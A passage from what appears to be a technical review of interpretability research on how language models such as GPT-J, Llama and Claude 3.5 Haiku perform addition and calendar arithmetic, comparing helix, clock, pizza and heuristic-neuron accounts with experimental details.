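Eleven of the 28 MLPs at the last token were enough for 95% of the MLPs' combined effect. They are in layers 14 to 27, except for 15, 24 and 25. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for $a+b$ describes the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and later layers use most of what these MLPs produce. From layer 19 on, the helix describes the outputs less well, and more of their effect goes directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the earlier MLPs build the helix and the later ones read it out.

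#### Neurons

Testing each of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons by patching would take too long, so the researchers estimated every neuron's effect from its gradient. They kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and set the rest to their average values. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. Almost three quarters of the neurons they kept were in the eleven MLPs of the proposed circuit.

They then modelled each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum it computes before applying its nonlinear function, as a combination of lines and waves:

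$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{Tt}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right)\right].$$

The coefficients $c$ set the size of each term, and the values $d$ set where each wave peaks. The formula thus uses 27 adjustable numbers to describe a neuron's response to 10,000 problems. When the fitted values replaced the actual preactivations, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons and their actual preactivations. The formula tended to fit the more important neurons better.

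The fits show the same change at layer 19, where the largest terms switch from waves of $a$ and $b$ to waves of $a+b$.

The experiment behind the 75% figure tests the readout more than the addition. The formula for a late neuron contains waves of $a+b$, which the researchers calculated from the true sum. Inserting the fitted values therefore gave the late neurons the answer, whether or not the earlier layers had computed it. A stricter test of the addition would replace only the neurons in layers 14 to 18, using only the waves of $a$ and $b$, and let the later layers run on the result.

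### Why a line alone would not be enough

Addition is a linear operation, so a model could in principle add two positions on a number line without needing circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well this would work on GPT-J's representations. They took the first 50 principal components of the numbers 0 to 99 after layer 0 and fitted a line to them, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. For each problem, they added the two numbers' positions on the line and checked which number's position was closest to the total. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

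A rough calculation shows why an $R^2$ of 0.997 is too low for accurate addition. It leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the typical error is about 1.6, which is more than the distance between neighbouring numbers. Adding two positions raises the typical error to about 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the total lands within half a unit of the correct answer about 18% of the time.

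The researchers suggest that the circles work like an error-correcting code, and compare them to the decimal digits people use when a slide rule would be too imprecise. They call this evidence preliminary. It shows that the line in GPT-J's first layer is too noisy for exact addition, but a model that relied on a line could learn a more precise one. The GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights may have done so.

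### What GPT-J gets wrong

A little more than half of GPT-J's wrong answers are numbers. Of these, 45.7% are exactly 10 too small and 27.9% exactly 10 too large. Zhou and colleagues had found the same tendency in GPT-J with different prompts.

One possible cause is a failure to carry, which would turn 37 + 25 into 52. If this were GPT-J's problem, its answers would be 10 too small mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. Their sample was large enough to make this result informative, with more than 400 errors of −10. If missed carries caused most of these errors, nearly all of them would involve last digits that add up to at least 10, compared with 45% of all the problems.

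The result also fits the idea of adding on circles, which needs no separate carrying step. On the circle for $T = 100$, 37 lies at 133.2 degrees and 25 at 90 degrees. Their angles add up to 223.2 degrees, which is the position of 62.

The researchers therefore looked for the fault in the readout. They used the logit lens on the 693 neurons responsible for most of the direct effect on the answer. Each neuron's effect on the scores of possible answers was typically periodic, often with the same period as the strongest wave in its input. The most common dominant period in the model's final scores was 10, so 52 and 72 get high scores whenever 62 does. Larger answers also tended to get lower scores, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10, and why GPT-J does worse on large sums.

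The readout is also difficult because the sums go up to 198. Numbers that are 100 apart, such as 62 and 162, share a point on all four circles and differ only in their position on the line. A period of 200 was surprisingly common among the effects of individual neurons on the scores, although the fitted helix has no circle with that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J may use this period to separate answers below 100 from those above.

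### Does a helix for the sum imply a clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark consider creating the helix for $a+b$ to be the central step of the clock algorithm. They found this helix at the last token in all three models, which they take as compelling evidence that all three use the algorithm.

The inference doesn't follow if "clock" means the algorithm from the small networks, which multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers. Other methods can also produce the helix for $a+b$. The table shows three ways to find the position of 37 + 25 on the circle for $T = 10$, where 37 lies at 252 degrees and 25 at 180 degrees.

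| Method | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Multiply coordinates: (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95 | 72° |
| Pizza | Find the midpoint, (−0.65, −0.48), at 216°, and double its angle | 72° |
| Lookup table | Retrieve the stored point for last digits 7 and 5 | 72° |

All three methods end at the position of 2, the last digit of 62. A later layer that converts this point into logits would work the same way in each case, so neither the helix for the sum nor the readout shows which method the model used.

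The neurons' inputs don't settle the question either. In layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J, these inputs are mostly waves of $a$ added to waves of $b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found inputs of the same form in small networks, including those classified as pizzas. A clock would need to multiply the two waves, and GPT-J would have to do most of that multiplication in the neurons' nonlinear function.

A group of neurons can even produce the clock's output without any of them carrying out a separate multiplication, as a derivation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows for networks with ReLU neurons. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the angles of the two numbers, each shifted by a starting angle that varies from neuron to neuron. A neuron's input is

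$$\cos\alpha + \cos\beta = 2\cos s\,\cos t, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\quad t = \frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}.$$

ReLU keeps the positive part of this. Averaged over all values of $t$, the positive part is proportional to $|\cos s|$, so the difference between the numbers drops out. The neuron then contributes to each candidate answer $c$ with a weight of $\cos(2s+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the angle between $c$ and the correct sum. The average over $s$ is

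$$\frac{1}{\pi^2}\int_0^{2\pi}|\cos s|\cos(2s+\delta)\,ds = \frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\delta,$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$. GPT-J's neurons don't use ReLU, and nobody has shown that they are arranged in this way. But the inputs and outputs that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured would look much the same if they were.

GPT-J's errors provide no clear evidence against the pizza algorithm. GPT-J usually gets the last digit right, whereas the pizza algorithm would sometimes get it wrong if it used only the $T = 10$ circle. But GPT-J also has a $T = 5$ circle, and using both could prevent those errors.

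Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they don't know the exact mechanism that creates the helix for $a+b$. They hypothesize that the model uses identities such as the one for $\cos(a+b)$, but they could not isolate that calculation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. They cite the pizza algorithm as proof that even a one-layer transformer has several ways to add. In a forum post about the study, Kantamneni describes the step as "conceptually akin" to going from $\cos(a)$ and $\cos(b)$ to $\cos(a+b)$. This is a looser claim than the paper's conclusion that language models use the clock algorithm.

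In that looser sense, the study supports a clock. It gives good evidence that GPT-J starts with the positions of two numbers on several circles and ends with the position of their sum on the same circles, and it narrows the step in between to a few MLPs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* is more critical, listing the study among those that focused on the geometry of representations without demonstrating how models implement it or compute with it. That criticism is fair for the step that combines the numbers, but it understates the value of the patching and ablation experiments, which show that GPT-J depends on the operands' helices when it adds.

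### The weaker result in Llama

The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, which adds better than GPT-J or Pythia. In Llama, the helix works well at the token for $a$, but the helix for $a+b$ fits considerably worse at the last token than it does in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms, and they suspect its gated MLPs are the reason.

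This explanation fits poorly with the clock, which mainly requires multiplication. A gated neuron can multiply directly, so Llama should be better equipped than GPT-J to run the clock. The difference could mean that GPT-J's method isn't a clock, or that Llama adds with a clock plus something else.

Llama's helix may also be missing some circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* traced much of the same model's addition to 28 neurons in a single layer, and its probes recovered waves of the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has no circles for 20 or 50. Adding them would show whether the fit is poor because Llama uses a different algorithm or just because those periods were left out.

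Even in GPT-J, the clock might be one of several methods running together. Subhash Kantamneni writes in his post that language models likely use "multiple algorithms coupled together", and the paper suggests that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Tokenization also matters, because a model like Gemma 2 9B, which has a separate token for each digit, must combine 3 and 7 into 37 before it can place the number on a helix.

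The paper also notes that some neurons that Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found important for addition in Llama 3 8B respond in patterns unlike any it identified in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the arithmetic of such models to many neurons that each apply a simple heuristic, rather than to a single algorithm.

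## Is the mechanism an algorithm or a collection of heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) presents the main alternative to the clock account. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them on arithmetic, and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that a single MLP neuron applies, such as raising the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer lies in that range. One rule can't identify the answer, but the correct answer satisfies many rules at once and so gets the highest total score.

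Nikankin and colleagues place this mechanism between a robust algorithm, which would work for any numbers, and memorization of individual problems. They accept that models have Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

### Finding the neurons

Each prompt had two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of the network matter, Nikankin and colleagues took problems the model solved correctly and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another random problem, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how far the probabilities moved towards the other problem's answer.

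In Llama 3 8B, the model the researchers analysed most closely, addition needed only six attention heads. Three of these were also used for the other operators, and they copy the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively, to the equals sign. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the MLPs of the later layers.

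The researchers patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and ranked them by effect. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of its neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The most important neurons differed partly between operators.

Faithfulness, the measure of success, was 0.97 for the addition circuit before the researchers reduced it to individual neurons. Faithfulness depends on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that the circuit solved 97% of the problems. If the correct answer were 158, and a circuit gave it a logit of 19.4 but gave 157 a logit of 20, the ratio would be 0.97, but the circuit would answer 157.

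The prompts also make the results harder to compare with those of Kantamneni and Tegmark. Given larger numbers and no instructions, GPT-J solved 23% of the additions, compared with 80.5% in their study.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and used the logit lens to see which answers the neuron's output makes more likely. They inspected the results and defined five types of heuristic.

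| Type | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Residue | A number or the result has a given remainder | Subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself, which favour 0 |
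| Several results | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | Quotients of 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the scores of matching answers directly. Others respond to just one of the two numbers, and their outputs often don't favour any sensible answers. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these neurons supply information to later layers.

They then automated the classification. To test whether a neuron detects sums ending in 4, for example, the procedure counts the problems whose sums end in 4, takes the same number of problems on which the neuron is most active, and measures the overlap between the two sets. For a neuron that promotes answers directly, the procedure first multiplies the activation by the neuron's effect on the correct answer. An overlap of at least 60% counts as a match. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one heuristic.

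This percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure tests each neuron against many ranges, remainders and digit patterns. The 60% threshold is also lenient for broad heuristics. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on parity would overlap about 50% with the even numbers.

### Do the answers depend on the heuristics?

In one of two kinds of ablation used to test the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of a single heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and generally fell less on other problems. They attribute the remaining accuracy to the other heuristics that support each answer, and to neurons that fail to fire on some of the problems they should cover.

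In the other experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each problem. For 226 − 68, these would include neurons that respond to an even first number and neurons that respond to a result between 150 and 180. Removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply to the problem. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

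These results show that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but not that they act as independent rules. A model that adds with waves would also fail if it lost the neurons whose waves peak at the correct answer.

In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model didn't lack relevant heuristics when it failed. Those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost than in the correct cases. Nikankin and colleagues contrast such failures with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a network can also run an algorithm imprecisely. For example, GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 could come from a noisy readout of a correct sum.

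To see how the heuristics develop, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000, starting with the earliest copy that performed well at arithmetic. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already had their final roles made an average of 79% of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing the matching neurons hurt arithmetic performance at every stage, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism.

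Gradual development doesn't distinguish heuristics from an algorithm, since the circuit in Nanda and colleagues' small network also formed gradually. Even the final Pythia model solved only 30% of the additions in this format.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to a range of tasks.

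The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate them. Its units, called features, each activate on relatively few inputs and are often easier to interpret than neurons. An attribution graph shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They checked the graphs by suppressing or amplifying features and observing the effects on later computation.

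*Circuit Tracing* distinguishes addition features that respond to one of the input numbers, lookup features that respond to a combination of the two, and features that respond to a property of the sum. For 36 + 59, they form two parallel paths:

- **Approximate size.** Features for the rough sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature, which favours sums ending in 5.

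Together, the paths identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct answer. This split between estimating the answer and finding its last digit resembles the approximation and classification in GPT-2-XL.

A lookup feature is like one entry in a memorized addition table. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the numbers end in those digits, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It differs from a feature for sums ending in 5, which would also be active for 7 + 8 or 2 + 3. If order doesn't matter, a complete table needs 55 entries. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the last digits to the tens, because the estimate of 92 already includes the extra 10.

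*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude was asked how it got 95, it instead described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about its internal mechanism.

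The transcoder may also affect what the features look like. It only approximates the original MLPs, and because its training favours rarely active features, it could divide a smooth response into several narrow ones. A set of lookup features might then represent neurons that respond more broadly.

### The same features in single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for Haiku's addition features in the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using the original neurons avoids the transcoder problem. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the output scores.

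They then used AUROC to measure how well the contribution identified sums with a particular last digit. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sum with that digit gets a higher contribution than a randomly chosen sum without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the contribution separates the two groups perfectly.

For each of the ten possible last digits of a sum, the best neuron scored between 0.94 and 1. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1. On average, it contributed 2.40% of the total score on those sums and 0.04% on all others. The researchers also found neurons for the tens digit, but these were noisier and may just track the approximate size of the sum.

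A control experiment tested for neurons that detect the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. One neuron detected odd and even sums, and one in the last layer lowered the output scores when the sum was not divisible by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. A collection of arbitrary rules could use remainders for any divisor, so the restriction to 2, 5 and 10 favours an account based on decimal periods.

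Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for multiples of 8 shows that the restriction isn't absolute, at least in subtraction. The numbers its output boosts most include 192, 384, 576 and 768, all of which are common in computing. The model may have learned this set from text, with no connection to arithmetic.

Some neurons have uses outside arithmetic. One responds to sums with 6 as the tens digit, and its automatically generated description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was US president for much of the 1960s.

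The replication covers features for the sum but not lookup features, which Arora and colleagues did not search for. A lookup feature helps explain how the model obtains a result, whereas a neuron for sums ending in 5 can simply use one that earlier layers have calculated. The contributions are also estimated from gradients, so they are weaker causal evidence than Nikankin and colleagues' ablations.

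### Symbols, words and code

If heuristic neurons are part of a general method for arithmetic, they should also be active when the same problem appears in another form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) compared arithmetic symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and kept those common to all three. When they set every other neuron in the later layers to its average, the shared neurons preserved nearly all the faithfulness for addition and subtraction. This took about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, depending on the operator and format. Removing only the shared neurons made faithfulness drop rapidly.

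The researchers also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from about 50 of these neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying them from random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from its activations. But they copied the activations from a run in which the model had already found the answer, so the experiment may have transferred the answer itself. It shows that the neurons represent results compatibly across formats, but the model could still calculate those results differently in each format.

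They then classified each shared neuron in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' method.

| Operator | Neurons with the same heuristic types in all three formats | Average overlap between two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |

The overlap is the number of types a neuron has in both formats, divided by the number it has in either. For example, a neuron with a range and a digit pattern for symbols, but only the range for code, has an overlap of 0.5. Roles are similar across formats but often not identical. Some of the differences may be due to the 60% threshold, since a small change in a neuron's responses can move it above or below the threshold.

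For additions written in symbols, about 79% of the labels in Llama 3 8B describe the result, such as its range or last digit, and the rest describe one or both of the numbers being added. But a neuron that fires when the sum ends in 4 needs an input that already depends on the sum, and the heuristic doesn't explain where that input comes from. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account has the same gap between the operands and the sum.

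### Two descriptions of the same neuron

Suppose a neuron fires when a sum $s$ ends in 4. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit-pattern heuristic. But the rule "1 if the sum ends in 4, otherwise 0" is also exactly a combination of waves:

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\left[1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos2\theta + 2\cos3\theta + 2\cos4\theta + \cos5\theta\right], \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi(s-4)}{10}.$$

The waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. When the sum ends in 4, they all peak and the expression equals 1. Otherwise, it equals 0. Any rule about the last digit can be written as a combination of waves with these periods, and vice versa.

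The classification procedure can't distinguish the two either. Suppose a neuron follows a smooth wave with $T = 10$ that peaks at sums ending in 4. It is most active on those sums, so it gets a perfect score as a detector of them, even though it also responds strongly to sums ending in 3 or 5. The procedure can also label a slow wave as a range and a wave with $T = 100$ as a rule about the tens digit. The model could therefore use Fourier features throughout, even though 91% of the neurons matched a heuristic.

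A neuron that combines waves could also act as a lookup feature. In McCracken and colleagues' model of small networks, a neuron adds a wave of $a$ to a wave of $b$ and promotes answers near the sum of the two peaks. If the waves have a period of 10 and peak at last digits 6 and 9, the neuron promotes answers ending in 5. It would also respond to nearby pairs such as 6 and 8, but a high threshold could restrict its response to 6 and 9.

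Whether to call the mechanism an algorithm or a collection of heuristics is therefore partly a matter of vocabulary. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, treats the two as opposing views and interprets probe results from Llama 3 8B Instruct as evidence that the model calculates rather than memorizes, but a model that combines heuristics also calculates. The two accounts can be tested when they make specific claims about the shape of a neuron's response, the directions that neurons share and the problems a model can solve.

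### Smooth waves or arbitrary tables

A wave assigns related values to neighbouring digits, while a lookup table can assign any value to each digit. The table below compares a wave that peaks at 4, a rule for 4, and a thresholded version of the wave. Thresholding subtracts 0.9 from the wave, multiplies the result by 10 and replaces negative values with zero.

| Last digit of the sum | 4 | 3 or 5 | 2 or 6 | 1 or 7 | 0 or 8 | 9 |
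|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with $T = 10$ | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Rule for 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholded wave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule and the thresholded wave are identical, so a neuron can respond sharply even when its input varies smoothly. The input, measured before the neuron's nonlinear function, is therefore better evidence of smooth tuning than the response. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits of lines and waves to these inputs in GPT-J are the most direct evidence for smooth tuning, although they don't rule out other patterns.

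In Llama, Arora and colleagues' results suggest that late neurons respond more sharply than a single wave would predict. If neuron 10677 followed a wave with period $T = 10$, both in its activation and in its effect on the scores, it would contribute about 1.6% on sums ending in 0 or 2. Those two digits alone would bring its average on sums that don't end in 1 to about 0.35%, nearly nine times the measured 0.04%.

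Neurons in earlier layers seem to respond more smoothly. The three earliest neurons that Arora and colleagues list for last digits, in layers 19 and 20, each respond to two neighbouring digits: 0 and 1, 6 and 7, or 8 and 9. There is no reason to expect a table to group neighbours. Another neuron in layer 19 responds to sums with a tens digit of 2 or 7, which are 50 apart. A single range covering both groups would include the numbers in between, but a wave with a period of 50 would peak at both. These are only a few neurons, but they fit a process in which broad waves become sharper in later layers.

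The Fourier spectrum can also be used to test whether a model relies on exact last-digit rules. An exact rule for one last digit has equal power at periods 10 and 3.33, and rules for parity or the residue mod 5 add nothing at either period, so a model that relied on such rules should have peaks of similar height at both. When GPT-2-XL did addition, the layers' effects on its output scores had a clear peak at 10 but not at 3.33. This suggests a smoother pattern than exact rules would produce, although peaks in the model's unembedding matrix could account for some of the difference.

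### Shared directions or isolated rules

Ten independent rules for the last digit could each write to the residual stream in an unrelated direction. If the neurons instead write positions on a circle with $T = 10$, all ten outputs lie in one plane, and the outputs for 4 and 9 point in opposite directions.

Existing ablations suggest that models represent the numbers being added along shared directions. Removing the nine helix directions in GPT-J did about as much damage as removing the whole vector, so the model doesn't store each operand as an unrelated item. The evidence is less clear for the answer. Zhou and colleagues removed all the fast waves from GPT-2-XL's outputs at once, which would also erase the contribution of any rule about the last digit. A more informative experiment would remove only the wave with $T = 10$ and keep the other four. An exact rule for a last digit of 4 would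 then still respond most strongly to 4 but would no longer be zero for other digits, while a neuron that writes only the $T = 10$ circle would contribute nothing.

### Unseen pairs of numbers

The accounts also imply different behavior on new problems. A table with a separate entry for each pair of numbers would fail on pairs that were absent from training. Nikankin and colleagues did not test their heuristics on unseen pairs, which would be hard to do with a pretrained model because its training text probably contains many short sums.

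Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2-XL succeeded on its test questions, which is evidence that it didn't learn a table of complete sums during fine-tuning. It could still have learned a table of last digits, because there are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits and the fine-tuning questions would have covered them all.

To tell whether a model adds using waves or a table of last digits, researchers would have to train it without any problem that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A table would then lack that entry, while a model that adds positions on a circle could still find that the answer ends in 5. Nanda and colleagues' small network passed a comparable test by solving pairs absent from its training data, which a table of the training pairs could not have done.

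## Does a model that places months on a circle add months on that circle?

Calendar questions can show whether a model adds months on the same circle it uses to represent them. A circle of months has a period of 12, while the circles for numbers have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. To find the month six months after August, a model could rotate August halfway around the month circle to February. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

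### How the month circle turned up

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for weekdays and months without looking for them specifically. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Because an autoencoder uses only a few directions at a time, it tends to learn many directions that fan out around a circle to describe the points on it. Neighbouring directions are similar, so the researchers grouped similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results.

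Researchers sorted about 25,000 directions in GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half by hand. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found circles for weekdays and months, with "winter" between December and January, but no other clear examples. They don't know whether such circles are rare or their method misses most of them.

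They then tested three models on prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting month with offsets of 1 to 12, and every starting day of the week with offsets of 1 to 7.

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

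Random guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 can do neither task even though it has both circles. A circle in a model's activations therefore doesn't mean the model can calculate with it.

### Moving a month around its circle

To see whether the other two models use the circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane to the activations at the month's token so that the months formed a circle. They then moved the activation to another month's point on the circle and set its components outside the plane to their averages over all the prompts. They did the same for weekdays. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other month or day. The two coordinates in the plane therefore contain most of the information about the starting month or day that later layers use. The effect faded around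 layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting month or day to the last token.

The plane the autoencoder found for Mistral's weekdays worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8, the original answer's logit was on average 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the researchers used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, but the fitted one had almost no effect. They also placed activations inside and outside the weekday circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

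These interventions show that the position on the circle determines which month or day the model starts from. They don't show how the model adds the offset, because changing August to September would have the same effect on a model that rotates the month and on one that converts it to a number.

Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral. The main directions of variation didn't show one, but a clear circle appeared once they subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the offset alone. They suggest the model may use something like the clock or pizza algorithm. But the model already represents weekdays on a circle, so its answers could form a circle regardless of how it calculated them.

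### Positions between the days

Engels and colleagues reported that "very early" on a given day shifted Mistral's activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as clock times did.

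They also moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle of weekdays at a constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. This doesn't rule out adding on the circle, since a rotation from Monday to Wednesday needs only the two endpoints.

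### What a decimal sum would look like

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, investigated how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, as well as ordinary pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. The number of months, days or hours added ran up to two full cycles, which allowed questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?"

The table gives the positions involved in "six months after August" on the month circle and on five decimal circles. The last column gives the position of 2, February's number.

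| Circle | Six | August (8) | Their sum (14) | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 12$ | 180° | 240° | 60° | 60° |
| $T = 2$ | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| $T = 5$ | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| $T = 10$ | 216° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| $T = 20$ | 108° | 144° | 252° | 36° |
| $T = 50$ | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14.4° |

On the month circle, 14 and 2 are the same point, so a model that adds on it would reach February without representing 14 as a separate number. All the decimal circles except $T = 2$ place 14 and 2 at different points, so a model that adds on those circles would need another step to turn 14 into February.

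### Finding where the inputs meet

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS learns a small subspace through training and exchanges only the part of the activations within that subspace between prompts.

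For example, suppose one prompt asks for six months after October and another for two months after April. If a subspace contains the starting month, copying that part from the first prompt to the second should change the answer to December, two months after October. Training adjusts the subspace, but not the model, so that as many exchanges as possible have the predicted result. The patched activation is

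$$h = h_o + RR^\top(h_c - h_o),$$

where $h_o$ is the activation from the prompt being changed and $h_c$ is the one from the other prompt. The columns of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. $R^\top$ reads coordinates in the subspace and $R$ converts them back, so everything perpendicular to the subspace stays the same.

Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for the starting value, the offset and the answer. For each task, they used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing, all from problems the model solved correctly. The table shows the percentage of test exchanges at the last token in layer 18 that gave the predicted answer. They patched the starting value and offset just before the layer's MLP, and the answer just after it.

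| Task | Starting value | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. This MLP probably combines the inputs, because the point where they can no longer be swapped separately is also where the answer can first be swapped. The two numbers in an ordinary sum were harder to separate even before the MLP, perhaps because the model had already partly mixed them.

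*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out that DAS doesn't set the size of each subspace by itself. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for the other tasks, and the largest size usually worked best. The limit of 8 may have been too low for months, because the five decimal circles in the table above would need nine dimensions, one for $T = 2$ and two for each of the others.

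Using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a month circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. On its own, this is weak evidence that the circle appeared only then, because the probe covers only the five directions of greatest variation. In Mistral, such directions had also failed to show the answer circle that Engels and colleagues later found.

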